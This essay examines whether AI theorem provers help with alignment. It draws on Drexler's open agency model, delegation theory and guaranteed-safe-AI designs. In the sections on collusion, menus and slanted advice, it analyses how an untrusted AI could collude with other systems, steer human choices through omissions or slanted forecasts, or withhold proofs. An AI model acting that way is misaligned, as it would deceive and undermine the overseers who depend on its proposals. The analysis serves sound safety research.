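It works by trying every action, so it is no help in practice. A better theorem would ask for a good enough action within a limited amount of computing. But even with a proof of that theorem, someone would still have to supply d and U. Nobody knows the exact laws of physics, and even if someone did, a usable description would have to be much coarser. Working out the consequences of an action is hard even with a good description, and so is judging the result. Soares concluded that anyone who could write all this down would have solved most of the alignment problem and could build the system directly. He allowed that some much simpler theorem might be enough, but he had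 never heard of a candidate.

The encryption example was similar, since the hard part was supplying the numbers.

In Yudkowsky's own example, an AI must make two strawberries that are identical down to the level of cells and put them on a plate, inventing whatever technology it needs, without destroying the world. He said that stating the theorem that an AI would do this is more than twice the work of aligning it. Nobody can copy a strawberry cell by cell, so the AI would have to be capable enough to do enormous damage along the way. A specification might manage to compare cells, but it would also have to rule out every disastrous way of making the strawberries and still permit a harmless one. The sorting program could damage only a list, so the only extra condition it needed was that its output be a permutation of its input.

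The reader had hoped for a more modest theorem, one proving that some method builds an AI that reliably pursues whatever goal someone writes down. Nobody in the discussion managed to state that theorem either. An AI built this way and told to make strawberries would make them, but would almost certainly destroy the world in the process. The method would still be progress, because current training methods don't reliably produce an AI with any particular goal.

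### What people would ask a prover for

azsantosk had a plan that needs no decisive theorem. Its owners would use a mathematical AI to earn $100 billion or more, in finance, chemistry, nuclear energy or anywhere else where better mathematics is worth money. They would spend the money on an international organisation to watch for dangerous AI research, and would then persuade the researchers to stop and governments to enforce a ban. The post puts the yearly budgets of the US National Security Agency and the CIA at $10 billion and $15 billion, so $100 billion would pay for both for four years. The AI would also help with the watching, by attacking widely used encryption and finding unknown flaws in software.

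One commenter objected, and azsantosk agreed, that this is really two plans, one to make a lot of money and one to save the world with it, and that many clever people are already working on the first. Another commenter warned that thieves would target an AI that earned so much. The weakest part of the plan is probably the ban, to which azsantosk admits having given much less thought. Proofs would supply money and stolen secrets, but they wouldn't help much with the politics of getting governments to accept a ban. An organisation that can read everyone's messages also poses a moral hazard.

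Logan Zoellner's *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* offers 20 uses in reply to the claim that provers would not help with alignment at all. Zoellner's oracle is much stronger than Alice's. It accepts a problem stated about as precisely as a mathematical olympiad question, writes the formal specification itself, proves it, and summarises the proof for people. It can also find an object with a required property. The uses include encryption that quantum computers cannot break, programs whose effects stay within a limited region of space and time, the best possible AI chip, a stock-trading algorithm, and a proof or disproof of the existence of God. For alignment, Zoellner suggests defining an AI as aligned if a simulation of all living humans, with unlimited time to study the world the AI created, would agree that it is.

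Commenters objected that most of these are not statements in formal logic. One wrote that a theorem can't make money on the stock market unless some contract pays out when a proof exists, and that finding the right theorem would then be the hard part. Another pointed out that the input to a theorem prover is normally formal already. Zoellner's oracle therefore does its hardest work in its first step, before it proves anything. Zoellner answered that the list was never meant to be practical, and guessed that two or three items would be feasible with AI systems in the foreseeable future.

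The Collatz conjecture is one item that needs no translation. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Zoellner includes it because a proof might bring new methods, some of which might be useful for alignment, which is the big pool argument again. Encryption is a better candidate because it is close to mathematics and plainly useful. But an unconditional proof that the kind of encryption used on the internet is secure would also prove that P is not equal to NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Nobody had proved that P is not equal to NP by early December 2026. The security of this encryption may be the closest thing to a theorem that people can state, cannot yet prove, and would use.

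### Could many modest theorems add up?

Bob dismisses contributions to a big pool, but some pools are worth filling. Suppose a computer system has 20 components, each with a 10 percent chance of containing a flaw that lets an attacker in, and that these chances are independent. The chance that the system has no such flaw is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

Verifying one component reduces its chance of a flaw to zero and raises the probability that the whole system is secure to about 0.135. Verifying ten raises it to 0.35, and verifying all 20, each with a modest theorem, raises it to 1, as long as the specifications cover every way into the system. The first proof adds little more than one percentage point, while the last adds ten.

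By the same arithmetic, the effort could easily be wasted, since twenty proofs, one for each of 20 such systems, would leave every system at 13.5 percent. The proofs have a large combined effect only if someone chooses them to fit together, and that person must know which systems matter and how their parts connect. Many modest theorems can therefore do together what no single one does, but they require planning that a decisive theorem would have made unnecessary.

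They also weaken Alice's safety argument. With one theorem, the AI chooses between two outputs, but with 20 provable theorems it can choose which to prove, giving 2²⁰ possible patterns, or about a million. This matters if people would build different machines after seeing different patterns, because the AI would then have some influence over which machine they build.

A long enough series of one-bit answers can produce a whole program. Suppose people want a program of 1,000 bits that meets specification s. They ask whether any such program starts with 0. If the AI proves that one does, they write down 0, and if not, they ask about 1. They repeat this for each remaining bit. After at most 2,000 questions, they have a program and a proof that it meets s. But whenever both bits lead to valid programs, the AI can choose between them by withholding a proof. If 1,024 programs meet s, it can steer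 people to any of them, and s may not cover the differences between them.

An experiment in solving modest problems with little planning began on 26 November 2026. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* (2026) describes Left to Solve, a website built by an 18-year-old engineering student in France. Anyone with a subscription to an AI coding agent can connect it to the site, where it picks an open problem and submits a proof in Lean. The site reported 2,616 solutions by the following Monday. Many of the problems came from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, and some of the accepted proofs correctly answered questions that someone had mistranslated into Lean. The solutions seem unlikely to combine into a larger result as the 20 components do, because nobody chose the problems for a common purpose. They may still be useful to people who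 study those sequences.

### How the Riemann hypothesis fell

A smooth formula approximates the number of primes below any number x, and the Riemann hypothesis implies that the formula's error grows at most slightly faster than the square root of x. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, while the square root of a trillion is one million.

Alpöge chose to work on the Riemann hypothesis himself, long before he had an AI to help him. After graduating from Harvard in 2014, he told CNN Türk that his dream was to solve it, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says the final push began when OpenAI announced a result on 6 October. By 16 November he and Claude had also proved the generalised form of the hypothesis.

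Alpöge also chose the approach. He had combined two ideas in a simpler setting, and he guided the work to the corresponding situation for the real problem. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him. For a certain sum of length X, Claude proposed a chain of mathematical transformations of length √X, which Alpöge thought would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* describes a footnote in which he conceded that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them might make no sense.

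After the release, dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same file, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The reviewers ran the final checks on an inert copy so that any malicious code in the original could not interfere. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) estimates that the proof's 17 million lines are probably more than all the Lean code humans have ever written. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that others soon cut the proof to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000.

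This setup was very different from Alice's box. Claude is a general model that talks to people, and Alpöge worked with it for weeks. The release contained about 175,000 files and 239 million bytes, or 1.9 billion bits, while the oracle would have returned one bit. So the episode can't show whether the sealed design would be safe. Claude also differs from the shallow prover that Yudkowsky imagined in 2021, because it can hold a conversation and write software.

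The proof of the Riemann hypothesis gives an idea of what the single bit would have been worth. Mathematicians had proved many results on the assumption that the hypothesis, or its generalised form, is true. The proof confirms them all immediately, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, and a trustworthy 1 from the verifier would have been enough to do this. The same article quotes the mathematician Hector Pasten, who expects a correct proof that people also understand to be "something like a Rosetta Stone" connecting different branches of mathematics. That benefit requires the text of the proof, which Alice's design destroys.

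### Counting the problems that fell

Alice guessed that a prover might advance mathematics by more than 200 years of human work. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) offers one way to measure the advance so far, by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them and counting how many were resolved in each period. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. The recent rate is more than 68 times the average for those 34 years.

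By this measure, half a year of work with AI matched more than three decades of work without it. That is less than Alice's 200 years, but it fits Bob's guess that some fields would be decades ahead. djbinder found no support for some people's suspicion that AI mostly succeeds by finding counterexamples, which can be done by searching many cases. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

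The ranking reflects what mathematicians write about, so a dull lemma would get no credit in it even if half the world's software depended on it. *Q* (2026), an August note on whether AI has sped up discovery, found that AI was clearly helping people produce more mathematics, with submissions of new papers doubling in some areas in under a year. But it too found the value of the work difficult to quantify.

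Many of the resolved problems come from OpenAI's release of 6 October. The company had given about 4,000 open problems to an unreleased model, mostly with a single prompt each, and published results on 372. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent of these were full solutions and another 27 percent solved special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6 percent of the problems posed. The paper estimates, very roughly, that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000. At that price, trying a problem is cheaper than thinking for long about whether to try it, at least when a failed attempt does no harm. OpenAI did not say which of the 4,000 problems its model failed to solve, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*. Outsiders therefore have less information than they could have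 when choosing what to try next.

### Outside mathematics

Bob asked how a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would save the world, and so far the proof has changed almost nothing outside mathematics. International Business Times notes that it has no immediate practical applications. In his blog post *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he knows of no direct practical implications of any of the October results. One is a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which engineers use throughout signal processing, but the gain is so tiny that he doesn't expect anyone to deploy it soon. Another speeds up the multiplication of large matrices, which accounts for most of the world's computing. A summary quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* suggests that this result could eventually have the greatest real-world effect, although nobody has yet found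 a case where the new method is faster in practice.

Aaronson thinks that people who harp on this misunderstand how mathematics becomes useful. He has no doubt that once mathematicians understand the ideas in all 372 results, they will use those ideas to do new things, some of practical value. He may well be right, and a few weeks or months is too short a time to judge. But the benefit he expects comes from people studying the proofs, so Bob's verdict of "useless" applies better to the sealed box than to mathematical AI in general.

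The ability to find such proofs has already had more effect than the theorems. Models of the same generation found the encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December. *Q* reports that AI is also credited with most of the extra vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 in cURL and OpenSSL, two widely used open-source programs. For Firefox and Microsoft products, AI's share of the increase was small, and the number of flaws known to have been used in real attacks grew much more slowly than the number of known flaws. azsantosk had named breaking encryption and finding software flaws as sources of power for whoever owned a mathematical AI. The technical half of that plan now looks much more realistic than it did when commenters discussed it.

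The proof alarmed Yudkowsky. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he called the Riemann hypothesis the obvious canary in the coal mine for dangerously advanced AI. He argued that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. Only a week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035. The danger of building such a system does not come up in the dialogue, because Alice's prover simply exists and the only question is what to ask it. In reality someone has to build it, and a company that learns to build an excellent prover has probably learned to build other things too.

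### Who thought up the theorems?

The successes of 2026 provide less evidence about Bob's claim that most of the work lies in thinking up the theorem. Mathematicians had already stated all of OpenAI's 4,000 problems and the problems in djbinder's ranking, so these could not have included the theorem that Soares wanted someone to state. Bob predicted that an owner of the box would make great progress on stated problems and little on the ones nobody can state.

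Some mathematicians describe their work in much the same way. David Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, recalls that once he had the right definitions for one of his best ideas, the rest followed more or less by itself. But he adds that research isn't always like that, and the line between thinking up theorems and proving them is less clear than Bob makes it. A long proof consists of smaller theorems that somebody has to invent. Claude invented many such theorems on the way to the Riemann hypothesis, after Alpöge had set the direction.

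Occasionally one of these smaller theorems is important in its own right. On 24 November, OpenAI published a long proof about the speed of matrix multiplication. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that two computer scientists, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, found that one step of the proof gives a minimum size for any circuit that decides whether a list of n items contains duplicates. The circuit needs at least about n(log n)ᵃ logic gates, for some positive constant a, a number that grows faster than n. For general circuits and comparably simple problems, researchers had been stuck since the early 1970s at minimums no larger than a fixed multiple of n.

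Nobody had asked the model for this theorem, which it came up with because it needed it for something else. OpenAI did not announce the theorem, and Zamir says it is unclear whether anyone at the company had noticed its significance. Two specialists had to read a difficult preprint to see that it mattered. Defector points out that mathematicians used to come up with good new conjectures while struggling with old ones. If AI systems now do most of that work, many of the next conjectures worth pursuing may go unnoticed in proofs that hardly anyone reads.

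## AI proposes tasks and people choose among them

Bob worried most about Alice's last proposal, which was to let the AI suggest which theorems to prove. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, has argued for years that people can safely let AI systems make such suggestions if they organise the systems as rival planners and critics and keep the choice for themselves.

### Drexler's division of labour

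*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) set out the first version. It described advanced AI as a large collection of services, which Drexler called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). Most earlier writing about the dangers of advanced AI had imagined a single, very capable agent with its own goals. In his summary of the report, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah describes a service as an AI system that performs a particular task, with limits on the time and resources it uses and on what it delivers. One service might translate a document. Another might create new services, so the collection could come to cover every task people want done.

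In Drexler's example of planning, engineering design, AI systems would help to write the specifications (s) as well as search for designs (x) that meet them. One system discusses with the clients what they want. Another turns their wishes into formal technical specifications, which the clients can revise as their aims become clearer. A third generates designs, simulates them and scores them against the specifications. Designs that pass then compete, and experience with the finished products improves later designs.

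People would still choose the strategy. Drexler argues that a system able to make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so its users lose little by choosing for themselves. People are too slow to make the decisions in missile defence and high-speed trading, but strategy seldom needs that kind of speed. American planners have revised nuclear strategy over decades, even though it provides for a very fast counterstrike. A decision maker in a hurry could still scan a list of good options and pick one by instinct.

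The systems also don't need to know what people value overall. Drexler proposes that they offer plans with different mixes of cost, benefit and risk, and drop a plan only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. People then express their values by choosing among the plans, so nobody has to write down U, the score that the portfolio formula gives to each possible world.

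Drexler applies this to cancer research. Nate Soares had warned that an AI told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler answers that nobody needs to assign cancer research as a single task. Separate systems would develop techniques, run experiments, model cells and compare proposals for funding. Regulators, doctors and legislatures would keep their present roles, and AI systems would explain to them what each proposal would probably mean for patients.

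In a later essay, written after large language models had become the most general AI systems, Drexler restated the arrangement as the "open agency model". People supply the goal as a prompt, several models write plans, and other models compare and criticise them. Once people have chosen a plan, further systems carry it out in small steps with schedules and budgets, while monitors report the results so that people can revise it. Most plans are discarded, and the rest must be clear enough for other systems to act on, so they can't stay hidden inside one model. Drexler considers a badly explained plan a good candidate for rejection. He wants this model to replace the picture of a single agent that has its own goals, makes plans that nobody else may be able to read, and carries them out itself.

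*Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues that people could still choose among tasks proposed by AI systems far more capable than they are, and compares this with the way people already run large projects. Nobody who worked on a Moon mission understood all of it, but the mission still succeeded. Drexler sees no level of ability at which this way of working breaks down, because a more capable planner writes better plans and a more capable critic finds more faults in them. People can also change course without a struggle if every plan includes provisions for revising it. He adds that AI systems could be steadier and easier to inspect than human staff, who have careers and private ambitions.

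The comparison is weak when it comes to checking the work. The head of a space agency can't check the engineers' calculations, but can usually find other engineers who will. In an open agency, other AI systems may be the only ones able to check a very capable planner.

### Would the components collude?

The arrangement fails if the planners, critics and monitors work together against the people who rely on them. Drexler's report lists conditions that make this easier or harder:

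| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| there are few systems | there are many |
| a partial conspiracy is enough | one defector can ruin it |
| the systems share histories and objectives | they differ, and some have opposed objectives |
| they deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do | each makes a single decision and most actions are hidden |
| they all know that these conditions hold | they lack much of this common knowledge |

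Drexler argues that good engineering favours the right-hand column anyway. Several different planners give people better options than one, and varied critics catch more mistakes. It is natural to use fixed copies of a model that keep no memory between problems, and to tell each copy only what its task requires.

Adding critics guards against conspiracy much better when the critics differ from one another. Suppose each critic would join a conspiracy with probability 0.9, and one honest critic is enough to expose it. If the critics decide independently, the probability that all of them join is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, for ten critics and about 0.005 for 50. If the 50 are copies of one model and always decide alike, the probability is still 0.9.

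The report expected a great variety of systems. A commenter on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objected that AI was heading towards one huge system that acts as a unified entity, and that ChatGPT was already more unified than readers of Drexler would have expected. The open agency essay partly answers this objection, since it describes roles that one very capable model could in principle fill. This preserves the division of labour but weakens the case against collusion, because copies of one model share a history. Different training and instructions would make the copies less alike, though perhaps not enough.

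Drexler also considers a worst case, in which every superintelligent system works out that others like it exist and decides to cooperate with them without communicating. He replies that these systems would also work out that some of the others are specialised judges and competitors, and would see that deception was too risky. His reply is good as long as the judges and competitors really are different.

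### Who assigns the work?

In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), Richard Ngo argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. Many tasks don't divide neatly. For example, to write his comments, Ngo needed an overall impression of Drexler's thinking, which kept changing as he wrote, and he couldn't see how separate services would share it. Choosing a portfolio may also be hard to divide, because the value of one result can depend on all the others.

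Ngo's most relevant objection is about the service that assigns work to the other services. It would need broad knowledge of the world and might have to follow complicated plans for a long time, so its developers could hardly keep it as narrow as a translation system. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. This overseer would in effect be doing portfolio planning. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too. If so, they disagree mainly about whether that version could compete.

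He also expects companies to drop a chief executive who can no longer improve on the AI's advice, and perhaps to tell the remaining system to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous. But Drexler's report predicts that senior people will keep their authority, since they would gain little by giving it up. Who is right depends more on competition and on when handing over a decision is advantageous than on how the services fit together.

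In the discussion below Shah's summary, Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, asked how limits on a planner would make its plans safe, since even in a bounded time it could write a plan to cure cancer that involved deceiving people and causing human extinction. Shah agreed that the danger would then be in the plan instead of in the planner's own behaviour. He thought this was easier to deal with, because people can read a plan and can ask for one that interprets their request sensibly, but he admitted that he couldn't really say why. Peter McCluskey, who also commented, first thought that Drexler would never let anyone give a system such a broad goal. After rereading the report, he concluded that senior decision makers would have access to such planners and would probably restrict everyone else's access. This restriction works only if fairly responsible organisations build these systems well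 before others can build anything as powerful, and McCluskey considered that assumption among the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis.

Dai was also unconvinced about the critics, services Shah had suggested that would warn people how disruptive a new technology might be or point out their blind spots. A person choosing a portfolio needs this kind of forecast. Dai asked how anyone would build such services, given how few past cases there are to learn from and how poorly those cases might carry over to new technologies. Shah had no design to offer and relied on the general trend of AI handling increasingly complex tasks. He accepted Dai's further worry that the most important protective services might arrive only after it had become hard to restrict access to more basic ones. Both were guessing in 2019, and researchers have since begun to measure how well AI systems judge research.

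### What a menu can do

Suppose there are 100 possible plans and an AI system puts five of them on a menu. A person studies the five and picks the one they like best. The system can get a particular plan chosen by listing it with four that the person likes less. This works for every plan except the person's bottom four, so the system can determine which of the other 96 the person picks, even though the person chooses freely from the menu.

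The system doesn't have to lie, and its omissions won't look suspicious, because every menu leaves out nearly all the possible tasks. The encryption example shows how an omission can lead people to choose a worse plan. With a 12 percent chance of late adoption, the migration software with the compiler is worth 6, and the migration software followed by the attack is worth 5.92. A third plan, holding the attack back until people have adopted the new encryption, is worth 6.64 if the secret never leaks. Someone who sees only the first two plans will choose the compiler and have no way of knowing that the third could have been worth 0.64 more.

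A menu can also include the best plan and describe it badly. In the same example, changing one forecast by two percentage points was enough to reverse the decision. Drexler's report has a partial remedy for such slanting. Suppose a client follows a piece of advice with probability p, following it is worth v, and ignoring it is worth v₀. If developers train an adviser to produce good results, its score is

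p·v + (1 − p)·v₀

When v is larger than v₀, the adviser can raise this score by raising p, so it has an incentive to exaggerate benefits and play down risks even when its advice is good. Drexler would score the adviser on v alone, the value of the result if the client follows the advice, so persuading the client would no longer raise the score.

Developers should make this change where they can. But they still have to measure v, and the effects of publishing an algorithm may take years to appear. If they use clients' ratings instead, the adviser will learn to write advice that clients rate highly. Drexler himself expects competition between AI developers to reward appealing advice over good advice, much as competition in news rewards stories that attract attention whether or not they are true. The change also doesn't help if a system has picked up some other goal in training.

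People who judge proposed tasks one at a time can choose badly even when the list is complete and accurate. Suppose that over several months an AI system proposes three verified programs to a company's security staff. One lists the machines that still run an outdated library. Another tests whether a machine has a certain flaw. The third installs software across a network without asking anyone to approve each copy. Each program is worth 1 to the company by itself. But a thief who steals all three can find the vulnerable machines and take them over, so the set is worth −10. Adding the third program changes the total from 2 to −10, so the staff should have valued it at −12. They could not have learned this from its specification, its proof or an honest description of what it does.

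### Limiting what the agent may pick

Economists have long studied a version of this problem, in which a regulator or manager depends on proposals from someone with different interests. *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010) describes a principal who lets an agent choose a project. The principal can verify the characteristics of the chosen project but doesn't know which other projects were available. In the basic version, the principal can't pay the agent to choose well, and can only announce in advance which projects are allowed.

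In an earlier version of the paper, Armstrong and Vickers (2008) explain the idea with company mergers. Suppose one merger would add 5 to a company's profits and leave its customers 1 worse off, for a total gain of 4. Another would add 3 to profits and give customers 2, for a total of 5. If a regulator who wants the largest total allows any merger with a positive total, the company will propose the first, because it earns more that way. If the regulator allows only mergers that don't hurt customers, the company has to propose the second, which has the higher total.

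The stricter rule can do worse than the looser one, because the second merger may not be possible. If it is possible with probability p, the stricter rule gives an average of 5p and the looser rule always gives 4. The stricter rule is better only when p is above 0.8.

More generally, Armstrong and Vickers prove that the best rule sets a minimum for a project's value to everyone else the principal cares about, and that this minimum depends on the project's value to the agent. The rule usually forbids some projects that would be better than nothing, because the agent may then propose a better one. When the agent must work to find projects, the principal may instead allow some slightly harmful ones to give the agent a reason to search. Developers can instruct an AI system to search, so they may have less need to allow such projects.

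People choosing from an AI system's menu could apply the main result and turn down plans that are merely good. How strict they should be may depend on how close the system's preferences are to theirs. Bengt Holmström, who began this line of research, found that under certain conditions a principal should give more freedom to an agent whose preferences are closer to the principal's. A manager who knows the staff can follow this advice, but users of a new AI system may have little idea how close its preferences are to their own.

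### A guarantee of half

*Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) gives a rule that doesn't require knowing this. An agent examines n candidates, drawn independently from the same distribution. Candidate i is worth xᵢ ≥ 0 to the principal and yᵢ ≥ 0 to the agent. The principal knows n and how the x values are distributed, and commits in advance to accepting a proposal only if its x is above a threshold θ. The agent then proposes the acceptable candidate it likes best.

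Let x\* be the value to the principal of the best of the n candidates. With the right threshold, the principal can expect at least half of E[x\*], no matter how much the agent's interests differ from the principal's.

The proof is short. Choose θ so that x\* is above it with probability exactly 1/2. (Kleinberg and Kleinberg deal separately with distributions in which no such θ exists.) Write (z)⁺ for z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and let S be the sum of E[(xᵢ − θ)⁺] over all the candidates. S is the average total amount by which candidates exceed the threshold. The best candidate can't exceed it by more than all of them do together, so

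E[x\*] ≤ θ + S

With probability 1/2, at least one candidate passes and the principal gets at least θ. This contributes θ/2 to the average. The principal also gets the whole excess whenever only one candidate passes, because the agent then has nothing else to propose. For any candidate i, the others all fail with probability at least 1/2, since all n candidates fail that often. The candidates are independent, so this is true however large xᵢ is. The excesses therefore contribute at least S/2, and

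E[value received] ≥ θ/2 + S/2 ≥ E[x\*]/2

Mathematicians already knew this argument from a problem about a gambler who sees offers one at a time and must take or refuse each before seeing the next. Kleinberg and Kleinberg noticed that delegation has the same structure. If the candidates arrive in order of the agent's preference, the agent proposes the first one that passes the threshold.

Take two candidates whose values are uniform between 0 and 1. Both fall below θ with probability θ², so θ is the square root of 1/2, or about 0.71. Exactly one candidate passes with probability 0.41, and is then worth 0.85 on average. Both pass with probability 0.09. If the agent always proposes the worse of the two, the principal gets 0.80 on average in that case. The overall average is

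0.41 × 0.85 + 0.09 × 0.80 ≈ 0.42

Always getting the best candidate would give 0.67, so the principal gets 63 percent of that, comfortably above the guaranteed half.

Half the time, though, the principal accepts nothing. With a general threshold θ and the same hostile agent, the average is 1/3 + θ − θ² − θ³/3, which peaks at about 0.55 when θ ≈ 0.41. With no threshold, the average is 0.33. The threshold of 0.71 is useful because the proof works for every distribution, but a principal can do considerably better by working out the best threshold for a particular distribution.

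In general, no rule can guarantee the principal more than half the average value of seeing every result and taking the best one. Suppose one candidate is a compiler that is certain to be worth 1, and the other is an attempt at a theorem that has a 1 percent chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing. Someone who could see both results and take the better one would get 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99 on average. If the threshold allows the compiler, an agent that prefers compilers will always propose it, and the principal gets 1. If the threshold excludes the compiler, only the theorem is left, and the principal still gets 1 on average.

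When the agent's preferences are unrelated to the principal's rather than opposed to them, the guarantee rises to 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent. If the principal can also see how much the agent values each proposal, the guarantee approaches 74.5 percent as the number of candidates grows.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg have a second version, which is closer to a list of open problems. Both sides know the whole list, along with each option's value x, its chance p of being feasible, and the cost c of finding out. The principal gives each option the score

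z = x − c/p

where c/p is the average cost of getting one success from options like it. A theorem worth 10 that costs 1 to attempt and has an even chance of success scores 8. A theorem worth 12 with the same cost and a 10 percent chance scores only 2. If the principal accepts only successes with scores above a suitable threshold, the guarantee is again half of what the principal could get by searching in the best possible way, with the costs subtracted. If the agent can try only a limited number of options, the guarantee falls to about 32 percent.

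### When the guarantee covers proofs and programs

A guarantee that holds however hostile the agent is would be very useful to anyone using an untrusted AI system. It holds no matter how many candidates the agent hides, but it requires that the principal see the proposal's true value and that this value not depend on other choices. Slanted descriptions violate the first condition, and sequences like the three security programs violate the second.

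People can sometimes see the true value of a verified artifact. If someone wants the smallest circuit that computes a given function, the checker confirms that a circuit computes it, and anyone can count the gates. If people have listed theorems and decided what a proof of each is worth to them, a proof that passes the checker has the value they assigned. In both cases people decided how to value a result before the search began, so they can find its value with the checker and a simple measurement.

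The value of an attack on present encryption depends on who will still be using that encryption when the attack comes out. The person choosing sees only a forecast of that value, which the AI system itself may have written, so a harmful task can pass the person's threshold. If people could see the true values, any sensible threshold would exclude the negative ones. Suppose that two candidates have values drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, and that a hostile agent can make either one look excellent. It will propose the worse one, which is worth −1/3 on average, so the person would do better to refuse everything.

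The condition that values don't depend on each other roughly holds in much of pure mathematics, where a proof about one number sequence seldom changes the value of a proof about another. It also holds for the compiler in the encryption example, but not for the migration software and the attack, or for a system whose last verified component adds far more security than its first.

Treating each complete plan as a single candidate avoids this problem, because the plan's x already includes all the interactions. The theorem then applies again, but the person has to see the true value of a whole plan, which is much harder to forecast. Among 100 artifacts there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three that might combine badly.

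The theorem also assumes that the agent does at least as well when a proposal is accepted as when none is. A system that benefits when people get nothing can withhold every candidate, just as Alice's prover could withhold a proof. The theorem guarantees only half the value of the best candidate the agent examined, so if the agent avoids looking where the good candidates are, x\* itself will be low. Kleinberg and Kleinberg conclude that knowing how many candidates the agent examined may matter more than knowing how much it likes its proposal. Developers can record how much computing a system used, but this doesn't tell them whether it searched in good faith.

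### What independent critics can repair

Rival planners are a very good remedy for omissions. In the earlier example, the first system's menu could steer a person to any of 96 of the 100 plans. If an honest rival adds a second menu of five plans chosen at random, the best of those five ranks about 17th out of 100 on average, because 101/6 ≈ 16.8. The person can always take that plan, so the first system can no longer steer them to anything they like less. The rival doesn't need to be clever or detect deception, but it must be independent, and the person must be able to tell which plan is better.

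That last requirement is hard to meet when descriptions are slanted. Some disputes between a planner and a critic are easy to settle. If the critic objects that a specification would accept a useless program, it can produce one, and the checker will confirm the objection. But if the planner puts the chance of late adoption at 10 percent and the critic puts it at 12, no checker can decide between them, so the person has to judge two forecasts that both sound well informed. More critics will help if their errors are independent, but if they all learned from the same records of how slowly organisations update their software, they may all be wrong in the same direction.

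Critics also raise false alarms. If each of ten critics independently and wrongly objects to 5 percent of honest plans, about 40 percent of honest plans will draw at least one objection. A person who rejects every plan with an objection will therefore lose many good ones, but someone who gets used to overruling critics will eventually overrule a correct objection.

Harmful sequences are the hardest to catch, partly because of Drexler's own precautions. A critic can object to the third security program only if it has information about the two the company already has. But Drexler makes collusion difficult by using critics that have no memory and are given only the information their task requires, so they would approve the program.

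The company could give a fresh copy of the critic the full record of past decisions each time. The copy would still have no private memory, but it would learn from the record how the other systems had behaved, and that knowledge is one of the conditions that make collusion easier. Drexler's report doesn't discuss this trade-off. A reasonable compromise might be to show the full record to only a few critics from different developers. Those critics would have to demonstrate any danger they reported, for example by running the three programs together on an isolated copy of the network.

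## Encoding human priorities so that machines can apply them

People who choose from menus that AI systems write still have to read every menu. At ten minutes a decision, choosing the roughly 2,600 problems that AI agents solved in one weekend of November 2026 would take one person about 11 working weeks. Three proposals would let machines make most of these decisions while people set the goals. People could write their priorities into a mathematical model of the world, judge a random sample of decisions and have AI systems predict the rest, or train an AI system on their opinion of each step it takes.

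### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically what would happen if an AI system produced a given output, and a *safety specification* sets out which effects are acceptable. People supply both. An AI system then proposes a plan or a control program, and a *verifier* checks it against the model and specification and either rejects it or issues a certificate. The certificate may be a proof that the output never violates the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does. Either way, it holds for the real world only as far as the world model is right.

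David Dalrymple sketched a design of this kind in 2022 under the name "open agency architecture". AI systems help scientists build the world model, the people affected state their preferences about its possible futures, and a verifier tests plans against the model and those preferences. The design differs from Drexler's similarly named open agency model, in which people choose among plans that some AI systems propose and others criticise.

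The 2024 paper grades world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would give if they worked. A simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1, and a set of causal models fully audited by human experts is at level 3. Level 5 uses no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. The sorting program is at level 5, since it sorts correctly whatever happens in the outside world. The paper also grades specifications, from 0 to 7. Engineers already write level 3 specifications, which cover limited properties such as keeping a robot from hitting anything. Level 7 would encode everything people might want in every situation, and a complete U for the portfolio formula would come close to that.

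### The portfolio as a checkable task

With these parts, choosing a portfolio takes the same form as proving a theorem:

find π and c such that V(m, φ, π, c) = 1

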